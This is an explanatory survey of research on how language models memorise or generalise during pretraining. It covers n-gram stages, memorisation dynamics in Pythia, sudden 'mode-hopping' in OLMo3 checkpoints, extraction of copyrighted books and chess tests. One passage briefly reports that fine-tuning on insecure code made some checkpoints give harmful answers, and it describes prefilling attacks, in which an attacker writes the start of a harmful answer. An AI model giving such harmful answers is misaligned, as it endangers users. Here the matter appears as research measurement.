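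Both versions of the task use the same next-token loss, and in both, the correct earlier steps make the later ones easy to predict. The versions differ in what the context supplies. In the first, the context lists a new graph each time, so the network can predict most of the path by copying connections from the list, but it has to trace the rest in a single pass through its layers. In the second, the context gives only the name of the path's endpoint, so the network has to store the connections in its weights, and it can arrange them gradually over many updates. Even when researchers trained only on the first step of the path, networks guessed in the first version and could be perfect in the second.

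Reversed facts gave the opposite result, with Gemini 1.5 Flash doing far better when the facts were in its context. The graph experiments avoided the reversal problem by training on both directions, but ordinary text often gives a fact in only one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that results are mixed when language models have to combine two stored facts, such as a person's birthplace and that place's calling code. It is therefore unclear how far their networks' success carries over to models trained on natural text.

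## How does the balance shift while a language model is being pretrained?

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks trained on artificial data. Researchers have also followed ordinary language models through pretraining by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals. By comparing checkpoints, they can see whether a model moves steadily from memorised predictions to general ones or develops both together.

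### From single words to longer runs

Early in training, a language model's predictions mostly reflect how common each word is. Michaelov and colleagues tested 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using sentences that did not occur in the training text. They compared the models' word probabilities with counts from that text. The match with single-word frequencies peaked first, then the match with pairs of words, and so on up to runs of five. After "once upon a", for example, a model at the earliest stage would predict a common word such as "the", one that had learned pairs would predict a word that often follows "a", such as "new", and one that had learned longer runs would predict "time".

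The order was the same in transformers and in two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV. A likely reason is that every batch contains many examples of common words, while any particular run of five words is rare, so the model takes longer to learn it.

Michaelov and colleagues also tried to predict the models' probabilities from three simple quantities: a word's frequency, its five-word count, and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it. These explained 86–98% of the variation, depending on the model, when word frequency had the most influence. The figure then fell but stayed above half, even for the largest models.

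A close match doesn't show that the network stores the counts. Counts describe real regularities of the language, so a model that had learned grammar and a good deal about the world would often agree with them too. Larger models moved further from the counts of single words and word pairs than smaller ones did, and began to do better on benchmarks at about the same stage. This suggests they had started to use information that short runs of words do not contain.

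Michaelov and colleagues suggest that any model trained by next-token prediction may have to pass through these stages. The evidence is much better for transformers than for Mamba and RWKV, since their models of those two designs had at most 169 million parameters and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

### A different rule for every token

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) used more flexible counts. Each rule takes up to seven of the latest tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. It then predicts whatever most often followed that pattern in the training text. In one children's story, a trained model had to continue "Roxy loved to". The closest rule matched a full stop, any single token, and then "loved to". Both the model and the rule predicted "play", but the story continued with "climb".

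For each token, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The rule's top prediction then agreed with the model's for 79% of tokens in the TinyStories children's stories and 68% in Wikipedia. It is tempting to conclude that the model is mostly a table of counts, but Nguyen chose each rule after seeing what the model had predicted. There were 378 rules to choose from, and the choice accounts for much of the agreement. On the children's stories, one fixed rule, which always uses the longest recent run of tokens that occurs in the training text, agreed with the model only 56.7% of the time. Choosing the best length of run for each token raised this to 65.6%. Choosing which tokens to drop as well raised it to 71.1%, and allowing wildcards raised it to 78.0%. (The 79% comes from a slightly different way of measuring which rule is closest.)

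A working count table would also need a way to decide, before the prediction, that Roxy's name doesn't matter here and "loved to" does. The rules don't provide one, and Nguyen calls them a description of the model's predictions rather than an explanation. The choice of rule also improved with training, as the closest rule's top prediction became more likely to match the actual next token even when the model's probabilities had stopped getting closer to any of the simpler rules. A rule with a wildcard is already a modest generalisation, because it pools many contexts and works for names that never preceded "loved to" in the training data.

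As in the study by Michaelov and colleagues, the models matched simple rules first and then moved away from them. Late in training, they were still getting closer to rules that used six or seven tokens but had started to move away from rules that used four or fewer.

Nguyen also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the stories ten times over, and its loss on the training text kept falling while its loss on new stories rose. With only the last two to seven tokens of a context as input, the model's loss eventually rose on the training text too. Nguyen interprets this as the model using its capacity to memorise long contexts at the expense of what it had learned about short ones, so repeating the text apparently moved the balance back towards memorisation.

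### Does memorisation come first?

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found no early period of memorisation that prepared the way for general rules in Pythia, a family of open models. They took passages from which the finished model could recite 32 tokens when given the 32 before them, and went through earlier checkpoints to see when this ability developed. They compared these passages with others that the finished model could not recite.

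In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on recited passages that occur more than five times in the training text was already lower than on comparable passages by step 256. For recited passages that occur five times or fewer, the difference appeared by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was right for more than 80% of the tokens in the recited passages, almost double the share in the comparable passages. Its score on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one, levelled off between about 5,000 and 10,000 steps. Eichin and colleagues conclude that memorisation and basic grammar develop in parallel.

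However, some of this early difference is probably not memorisation. If a passage occurs five times, at random points in training, there is at most about a 5% chance that any copy appears in the first 1% of the steps. A lower loss at that stage must mostly come from the passages being easier to predict, or from very similar text elsewhere in the corpus. Some of the passages that end up memorised may be ones that general knowledge of the language already made easy to predict.

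Eichin and colleagues' main contribution is an account of why some passages need many repetitions. They split each update to the weights into the parts that come from different training passages. The effect of one part on the loss for a given passage is

change in loss = −(sensitivity) × (size of update) × cos θ

where sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the passage reacts to changes in the weights, and θ is the angle between the update and the direction that would lower that loss fastest. If the cosine is 1, the update is as helpful as an update of that size can be. If it is 0, the update has no effect on the passage, and if it is negative, the model partly forgets it.

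A passage's own update had a cosine of 0.3 to 0.4 for the frequently repeated passages that the model learned to recite, about 0.25 for the rare ones it learned to recite, and about 0.18 for those it did not. Updates from other text had a negative cosine for the frequent passages and a cosine near zero for the rare ones. So training on other text keeps weakening the model's memory of the frequent passages, which only further copies restore, but it has little effect on its memory of the rare ones. This helps to explain how a model can recite a passage it has seen only a few times.

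These measurements come from 32 passages of each kind, and Eichin and colleagues had to simulate the updates because Pythia's developers did not publish the optimiser's internal state. An intervention gives the account some independent support. When the researchers set to zero a very small fraction of the weights, identified by the calculation, Pythia could no longer recite the memorised passages, while its loss on the other passages hardly changed.

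Small networks trained on a known grammar can clearly generalise before they memorise. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained transformers on six-token strings from an invented grammar. Someone who knew the grammar perfectly, but not which strings were in the training set, would need 20.93 bits to encode each string, so a shorter code for a training string must come from memorising it. At first, the code lengths for training strings and new strings fell together towards this value. Later, after many passes through the same data, the two larger networks began to encode training strings in fewer bits and new strings in more.

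### Grokking in a single pass?

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, reached a different conclusion about OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They report that it first memorises a group of training samples and only later improves on related benchmark questions, as small networks do when they grok arithmetic. This happened at different times for different groups of samples, and there was no single moment when the model as a whole began to generalise. Mathematical samples that took longer to memorise also had a longer delay before the related improvement.

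They counted a sample as memorised once the model's loss on it had fallen below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned ten checkpoints to follow instructions and tested their accuracy on questions about mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

Li and colleagues also looked for a measure of generalisation that needs no test questions. OLMoE is a mixture of experts: each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any given token. A sample's pathway is the list of experts that contribute most to processing it in each layer. To compare two samples, Li and colleagues counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one pathway into the other. After the loss on a group of samples had levelled off, their pathways continued to become more alike, which suggests that the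 model was still finding shared ways to process them.

The average difference between pathways had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with benchmark accuracy, depending on the subject. A second measure, how smoothly a sample's pathway runs from one layer to the next, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. The training loss had correlations of −0.07 to 0.79, whereas a useful loss measure should have a strongly negative correlation with accuracy.

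The word "grokking" is hard to justify here. In the arithmetic experiments, networks trained on the same equations many times and fit them long before they could solve new ones. OLMoE trained on most of its text about once, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a sample may settle before the model has trained on it. In that case, a low loss shows generalisation rather than memorisation. Their loss thresholds were also generous. For chemistry they tested values from 1.5 to 2.0, or 2.2 to 2.9 bits per token if they used natural logarithms, as is usual. If a model had stored a passage word for word, its loss on that passage would be close to zero.

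The delay Li and colleagues found is therefore between predicting a kind of text fairly well and answering questions about a related subject. This is a useful observation, but answering benchmark questions may simply need more knowledge or skill than predicting the text does. The pathway correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because they use only those of the ten checkpoints that came after accuracy had begun to rise, and any two quantities that change steadily over a few checkpoints will be strongly correlated. Li and colleagues do have one good piece of evidence against a general drift, which is that the pathways for mathematical samples did not become steadily more like those for code.

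### Six tests that set a pattern against the task

The studies above describe fairly smooth changes. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found sudden ones. They tested checkpoints of two families of open base models, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), with prompts in which a tempting pattern leads to one answer and the actual task to another:

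| Test | Prompt | Answer from the pattern | Answer from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answer | Film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, then a favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repetitive answer | Equations that all have the solution 83, then −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answer | Sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truthy answer | Claims that are obviously true or false, then the claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year | False | True |
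| Intuitive answer | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more. How much is the ball? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Persona | About 90 to 100 facts about an unnamed historical figure, then a question such as the name of the person's doctor | None defined | The doctor's name |

In the first five tests, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers, so it could not fail just by writing its answer in the wrong format.

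On sums with successive answers, OLMo3-32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% of the time after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% of the time after 2.21 trillion. Its training loss and its scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed over the same period. Wen and colleagues call this switching mode-hopping. It also occurred in the other tests and in Apertus, and it continued after trillions of tokens. In the persona test, OLMo3-32B could name Hitler from the facts about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on the further questions swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

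The switches also affected what the model learned from fine-tuning. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Wen and colleagues repeated this training from different checkpoints, and it made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

Small networks trained on a limited number of tasks can also lose a general method, but their loss on the training tasks fell as this happened. In OLMo3, the ability comes back, and its temporary disappearance isn't visible in the loss.

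### Explanations that do not fit

Measurement noise alone should make scores on ordinary tests fluctuate too. Wen and colleagues found stable scores when they tested the same checkpoints on ten common datasets, including sentiment classification with correct labels and mathematical word problems. They also averaged every result over four random choices of examples.

A sharp jump in accuracy can hide a gradual change, because the model is marked wrong as soon as another answer becomes slightly more probable than the right one. The researchers therefore plotted the difference between the two probabilities, and the switches remained. This is good evidence that the switches are abrupt, though not conclusive, because probabilities also change steeply when two answers are nearly tied. If there are only two candidates, and the model's score for the right answer goes from 2 points above the wrong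 answer's to 2 points below, the right answer's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12. A moderate shift in the balance between two methods could therefore look like the sudden loss of one of them.

The models were trained on between 9 and 90 times as much text as a standard formula gives for their size, so too little training can't be the reason. A change in the type of training data can't be the reason either, because Wen and colleagues used only checkpoints from the main stage of pretraining, in which the text was randomly shuffled.

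Training can also make the weights jump back and forth from one step to the next. To test this, the researchers trained a checkpoint for one more step. The answers hardly changed even with a large learning rate, which rules out instability between neighbouring steps. A slower drift is still possible, because the checkpoints at 81% and 0% are 20 billion tokens apart, which is a great many steps. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the switching but did not remove it.

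### One switch or many?

Mode-hopping seems to involve many separate switches, rather than the whole model alternating between two states as the name suggests. The correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43 between two sets of film reviews with flipped labels, and close to zero between reviews and topic labels. It was high only between paraphrased versions of the same dataset. Wen and colleagues suggest that the misleading cues differ between datasets. For instance, one of the two review sets has much longer reviews, with more words like "happy" and "sad".

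The tests also require different behaviour. A model has to follow the examples in the prompt over what it learned in training to pass the flipped-answer test, but it has to ignore a pattern in the examples to pass the repetitive and successive tests. A model that began to rely more on its context could therefore improve on the first test and get worse on the others.

The wrong answers also come from general patterns rather than memorised text. Continuing 1, 2, 3 with 4 is one such pattern, and matching a verb to the nearest noun is another. On most of the tests, checkpoints differ in whether the model uses a shortcut or the right rule.

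Larger models used the right rule more often. On some tasks, such as counting letters when every example has the same answer, OLMo3-7B stayed near 0% throughout training, while OLMo3-32B often succeeded and then suddenly failed. Results on different datasets were also more strongly correlated in the larger models. But larger models still switched, and they had no advantage when Wen and colleagues compared models at the same total computation instead of the same number of tokens.

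### Choosing a checkpoint

The last checkpoint may not be the best one to train further if these switches matter outside the six tests. Wen and colleagues chose two checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, one saved after 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one saved after 4.9 trillion that did badly. They gave both the same further training in mathematics and tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores 25%. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%.

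After general training as an assistant, the earlier checkpoint also did better, by 53% to 21%, on a test of robustness to prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. On both tests, it also did better than the checkpoints from the end of pretraining and from the next stage. The gap is large for 0.4 trillion tokens of extra training, but the researchers picked the two checkpoints for their contrast. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens was still the best when they tested others nearby, but this doesn't establish how well the six tests would predict later performance for checkpoints in general.

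### Is it a competition for capacity?

Wen and colleagues suggest that the switches happen because shallow patterns and general mechanisms compete for the model's limited capacity. On this account, the model learns shallow patterns early, and the text in each stretch of training determines which kind of mechanism predominates. They present this as a way of thinking about the results, and did not measure how much capacity either kind uses.

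Their evidence is one small experiment on sums with successive answers. They continued training a checkpoint of OLMo3-32B on three selections of its pretraining text. The model kept switching between the pattern and the correct answers when the selection was random. It settled on the pattern when trained on text that had moved the original model towards the pattern, and on the correct answers when trained on text that had moved the original model towards those. The choice of text can therefore steer this behaviour, but mechanisms besides a shortage of capacity could produce the same effect. It is also unclear how the selections differ, because any two stretches of 20 billion tokens in a shuffled corpus should contain almost the same mixture of text.

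Wen and colleagues also tested the related idea that a general solution is a simpler one. They computed several measures of complexity from the model's activations and gradients, and compared them with its accuracy across checkpoints. When they chose the best layer for each measure, the average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but random numbers reached 0.4 with the same selection. Checkpoints that did well on the tests could be either simple or complex by these measures.

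## How much training text do language models still reproduce?

Even a model that has learned many general rules in pretraining can reproduce some of its training text. In extraction tests, which prompt a model with the opening of a passage, the amount reproduced ranges from almost nothing to nearly a whole novel, depending on the model and the book.

### The probability of reciting a passage

A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may recite a passage on one attempt and depart from it on the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated how likely a recitation is. They took 100 tokens from a book, used the first 50 as the prompt, and multiplied the probabilities that the model gave to the remaining 50:

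p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. This is a strict test, because the model has to give the right token a probability of about 87% on average. If it gave every right token a probability of 25%, which is good for ordinary text, p would be about 10^−30.

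Cooper and colleagues checked for false alarms by testing Llama models on four books published after those models were trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. From one such book, it could reproduce only widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible.

### Two hundred books

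The researchers then moved the 100-token window through whole books, ten characters at a time, and calculated what share of each book lay in at least one extracted continuation. They did this for 200 books and 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from 2023 and 2024. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half of the 200 at random and half by hand, including some very popular titles.

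Most models reproduced little or nothing of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which reproduced the most, could continue only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 word for word. But the rate varied enormously between books. The table gives the share of two novels that three models could reproduce with a probability of at least 1% and at least 50%. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels.

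| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Given the first few words of the first *Harry Potter* book, Llama 3.1 70B could produce a nearly exact copy of the whole novel. It could do this and still store almost nothing about the average training text, because one novel takes up only a tiny fraction of its capacity.

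The books that models reproduced at length were often popular ones that other websites quote, so many of their sentences probably appeared repeatedly in the training data. But popularity can't explain the differences between models. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek 67B. All the Llama models were trained on Books3, and newer ones generally reproduced more than older ones of similar size. We don't know whether the Qwen and DeepSeek models were also trained on it.

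According to heise online's *Autocomplete*, a January 2026 study of fourteen books and four production models found that such models can reproduce large parts of some books almost word for word. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### What makes recitation likely

In the best-known early measurements, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-Neo models recited more text when the model was larger, the text occurred more often in the training data, or the prompt was longer, according to the survey *SoK* (2023). *Merlin* (2026) reports that the effect of repetition was log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in the number of copies raised the share of passages recited by about the same amount.

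Frequently repeated text also tends to be formulaic, so comparisons of naturally occurring text can't fully separate the effect of repetition from the effect of predictability. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by adding passages, biographies and test questions to the training text and choosing at random whether each item would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of which came from the inserted text.

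The controlled experiment confirmed that repetition and model size both increase memorisation, but the number of copies alone is not enough to predict it. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, where more other text separated them. When Wei and colleagues inserted the items only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies over the whole run, although the weight updates were smaller by then.

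How many times a model must see a text to memorise it depends on how memorisation is measured. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss on it, but exact recitation only became detectable at 16 copies. With 16 copies of a biography, the model could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained the text before it, but did much worse if the prompt contained only the person's name.

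Language models can reproduce much more of a text when given longer prompts. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. However, the gains level off, and Cooper and colleagues found long sections of some books that the model could not reproduce with any prompt length they tried.

### Can a model recite text it has seen once?

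Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue that apparent cases of memorising rare text are probably an illusion. Of the passages that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters could recite, they examined by hand the 6% that seemed rarest in its training text. Over half followed a template, with the variable parts usually given in the prompt. Others were variants of more common text, continued an obvious pattern such as a numbered list, or combined familiar phrases in a predictable way. Some could already be produced by a checkpoint saved before the model reached them in training, so they were not memorised.

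They also tested this directly by inserting new passages into a single batch and continuing training. With 128 sequences in the batch, the model could later recite at most 12 tokens of a passage on average. The effect was weaker in larger batches, and Pythia's actual pretraining used 1,024 sequences per batch.

This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that one copy of a test question can improve a model's accuracy on it. But a slight change in probability may be enough for a model to choose the right answer, while reciting a passage requires it to get every token right.

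General knowledge of the language also helps a model memorise. When Huang and colleagues inserted the same passages into the training of different Pythia checkpoints, the later checkpoints learned to recite longer stretches. The models also generally memorised ordinary passages more easily than the same tokens in random order. A good language model already predicts much of an ordinary sentence, so it has less to store. This may be one reason newer Llama models recite more than older ones.

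The researchers tested which recited tokens depended on the prompt by replacing the model's internal activity at individual prompt tokens with activity from unrelated text. Some recited tokens changed, but others stayed the same, which suggests that the model produced those by ordinary prediction from the words just before them. A model can therefore recite a passage word for word partly by applying general rules.

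### Copies that are not quite the same

Developers try to reduce memorisation by removing repeated text before training. *Merlin* cites an experiment in which removing exact repeats cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. Carlini and colleagues found a smaller benefit. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, models trained after exact repeats were removed recited 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for models trained without that step. Removing repeats made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies, and the researchers suspected that it had missed copies with small changes.

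Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such near-duplicates matter. They inserted invented 100-token passages, together with altered copies, into the further training of four small models. Then they tested how well the model's probabilities revealed whether it had seen a passage, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. These are the results for GPT-Neo 1.3B:

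| Change to each copy | Effect, as a share of an exact copy's |
|---|---:|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 20-token pieces scattered through the training text | 0.48 |
| One random token inserted between every two tokens | 0.21 |

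Two copies, each with a tenth of its tokens replaced, therefore had more effect than one exact copy. The effect was much weaker when the pieces were scattered, so the model had also learned how the pieces fit together despite the random tokens between them.

Near-duplicates are common in real training text. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), examined repeated passages in the Pile, the collection that Pythia trained on. Almost 30% of them also had a near-duplicate with at most four tokens replaced. In SlimPajama, from which the developers had already removed duplicate documents, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near-duplicates that differed by no more than about a tenth of their tokens. If each near-duplicate counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, removing only the exact copies would leave the equivalent of 1,800. This is a rough extrapolation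 from experiments with far fewer copies, but it shows why removing exact repeats may do little to stop models memorising very common text.

These results limit the argument that varied contexts push a network away from storing text. The contexts in these experiments varied, but the network still learned the passage that the copies had in common. Memorisation depended mostly on how many tokens the copies shared. Replacing words with plausible alternatives preserved only slightly more of it than replacing them with random ones.

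Changing a few words of a text mainly adds to a model's memory of that text, but more thorough rewording can help the model recall the facts without being prompted with the text. Wei and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on many paraphrases of each biography. When the prompt contained only the person's name, this model recalled personal details more accurately than one trained on many exact copies. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's results on invented biographies.

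### How new is the text that models write?

Extraction tests use prompts designed to produce recitation. To measure how much models copy in ordinary use, researchers let them write freely and count the word sequences that don't appear in the training text. People also reuse common phrases, so researchers compare the result with human-written text.

*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 and three small models trained on Wikipedia articles. Only 2–3% of the word pairs in the Wikipedia models' text were absent from the training data, compared with 6% in human text. But sequences longer than about six words were new more often in all the models' text than in human text. GPT-2 coined words such as "IKEA-ness", and 74% of the sentences written by one of the Wikipedia models had a grammatical structure that no training sentence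 had. In rare cases, however, GPT-2 copied passages of over 1,000 words exactly.

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, found the reverse for Pythia 12B. Its short sequences were slightly more novel than human text, with 8% of token pairs new compared with 5%. Its longer ones were less novel: 93% of ten-token sequences were new, compared with 98% for people. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite result, but it contradicts the abstract and these percentages, so it is probably a mistake.)

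The two studies' results on long sequences may differ partly because they used different human text for comparison. McCoy and colleagues used held-out text from the same source as the training data. When Merrill and colleagues tried this with the Pile, 13.6% of the held-out documents shared a run of 100 tokens with the training text, far too many to be chance. Pythia's text was more novel than the held-out text at every length. Merrill and colleagues' main comparison avoided most of this duplication by using Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected.

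How much a model copies also depends on how researchers choose tokens from its probabilities. McCoy and colleagues allowed only the 40 most probable words at each step, which favours familiar phrases, while Merrill and colleagues allowed any token. When Merrill and colleagues always took the most probable token, the share of new ten-token sequences fell from 93% to 69%. Larger Pythia models also copied more than smaller ones. Much of what they copied was standard text, such as a software licence with 45,000 copies in the Pile.

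Most longer sequences in the text that models write freely are new, so simple copying can't be the general explanation for how they write. But novelty doesn't necessarily show a good grasp of the language, since random words would score highest for it. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-2's new sentences were usually grammatical but fairly often contradicted themselves or made little sense.

### When is it right to memorise?

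In 2020, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that a learner may have to memorise individual examples to do well on new ones. The argument applies when many kinds of item are rare but together make up a large part of the data, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. A learner that has seen only one item of some kind can't tell whether that item is an error or a typical example of something rare. If it ignores all such examples, it will fail whenever those rare kinds come up again.

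Suppose there are a million book titles, all equally likely to be mentioned, and the training text contains a million mentions in total, each pairing a title with its author. About 368,000 titles will appear exactly once, and about as many will not appear at all. A model can't infer the author from an unfamiliar title. A model that remembers an author after one mention will therefore know the author in 63% of new mentions, compared with 26% for a model that needs at least two.

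Huang and colleagues also cite a 2021 result that accurate learning can require a model to memorise even irrelevant details of its training examples. The intuition is that a learner that has seen only one example of a rare kind can't tell which details will matter later.

But this argument does not explain most word-for-word recitation. Huang and colleagues point out that the passages language models recite are not rare. A model can also remember an author without storing a sentence word for word. In practice, models memorise rare items less well than they should according to this argument. A single copy of a test question in the training text can improve their answers to it, but they may forget what they saw early in training.

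The training objective rewards reciting common passages, such as software licences, because the same text will almost certainly come up again.

Memorising text that developers don't want the model to store can also lower the loss on held-out data. If a web crawl contains many copies of a page with someone's telephone number, held-out text from the same crawl may contain the page too, in which case memorising it lowers the loss on both the training text and the held-out text. The duplicated documents in the Pile show that this can happen with ordinary held-out data. A low loss on such data is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned general rules, and the remedy is to remove the duplicates.

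Memorisation makes prediction itself worse when a model carries a memorised answer over to a case where it is wrong. The WinoGrande test uses pairs of sentences in which a small change reverses the answer. Wei and colleagues added one sentence from some of the pairs, with its answer, to the training text. The models then did worse on the other sentence of those pairs than on sentences from pairs they had never seen.

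## Do current models cope when a familiar problem is changed?

Training models on one WinoGrande sentence made them worse at its twin, a nearly identical sentence with the opposite answer. Researchers can look for the same effect in a model whose training text is secret by changing a problem it has probably seen and checking its answers.

We can't attribute current models' scores on these tests to next-token prediction alone. After pretraining, developers train the models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers rather than accurate prediction of the next token in a text. Many models also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The switches between patterns and rules in OLMo3's checkpoints, by contrast, came from base models.

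### Two ways to change a problem

Suppose one problem in the training text is to work out how much a baker earns in 5 days if she sells 12 loaves a day at $3 each. The answer is $180. One way to change the problem is to keep the numbers and replace the story, so that a florist sells 12 bouquets a day. A model that multiplies would still get $180, but a model that had stored the problem by its wording would have no matching answer to recall. The other way is to keep the wording and change a number. If the baker works for 7 days, the answer is $252, but a model that relies on its stored copy will still answer $180.

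Changing a problem's answer tells us more than changing only its story. When only the story changes, a model may recognise the problem and recall the right answer. When the answer changes, the model's mistakes are evidence too. A model that multiplies may make a mistake, but it isn't especially likely to get the original answer, 180.

Either change can also accidentally make the problem harder, in which case even a model that reasons will do worse. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show how the model solved the original problem, just as a low test loss doesn't determine how a network will behave on other kinds of text.

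### Chess positions that nobody plays

In chess, researchers can keep the rules the same and make the position less familiar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested language models on 1,500 positions, 500 of each of three types:

- Common positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players, so the models' training text probably discusses many of them.
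- Natural but unseen positions come from ten random legal moves by each side, starting from the usual set-up, and do not occur in the database.
- Random positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side scattered over the board.

The models had to name the best move. They made far more illegal moves as the positions became less familiar:

| Model | Illegal moves, common (%) | Illegal moves, natural but unseen (%) | Illegal moves, random (%) |
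|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

(The GPT figures are for moves written as a start and a target square, and the other two rows are for standard chess notation. Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings.)

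The moves also got worse. The researchers used Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. They counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000, the same as being checkmated. Gemini's moves lost an average of 14 in common positions, 207 in natural but unseen ones and 729 in random ones.

They also compared the models' legal moves with those of a player who picks legal moves at random. In common positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much as the random player. In random positions, none of the GPT models did better than the random player unless it could reason at length.

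### Are the random positions simply harder?

People probably also find it harder to choose a good move in a strange position, and the study had no human players for comparison. Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on the illegal moves. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who knows them may need more time on an unfamiliar board but should not break them more often. The researchers cite an experiment in which both experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time when looking for a particular kind of attack on the king, even when letters replaced the piece symbols. But that task was much simpler than choosing a move on a full, random board.

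The random positions also differ from the others in how often the player to move is in check, meaning that their king is under attack. A player in check must deal with the attack, so most other moves become illegal and an illegal move is more likely. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, 3.4% of the natural but unseen ones and 0.4% of the common ones. Depending on the model, positions in check accounted for 57–97% of illegal moves on random boards.

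This explains only part of the difference. Among positions without check, GPT-4o still made illegal moves in 51.7% of random ones and 32.7% of natural but unseen ones. But GPT-5 with moderate reasoning had trouble almost only when in check, making illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with check and 0.9% of the others. Its failures look more like trouble noticing or answering an attack than a general inability to apply the rules.

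The notation may also cause errors. The models received each position as a line of text in which letters stand for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. The text for common openings appears in many places online, so a model may process it as familiar chunks, while the text for a random board may break into unusual fragments. A model could know the rules and still misread where the pieces are. Pleiss and colleagues reply that depending on familiar notation is itself a failure to generalise. That is reasonable, but it would be a different failure from not knowing the rules, and they did not test other ways of presenting the board.

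In 40% of the random positions, Claude did not follow the instruction to give a short answer and was cut off at the limit of 1,024 tokens. Excluding these answers lowers its rate of illegal moves in random positions from 72.0% to 54.3%, which is still far above its 2.2% in common positions.

### Does reasoning help only with familiar positions?

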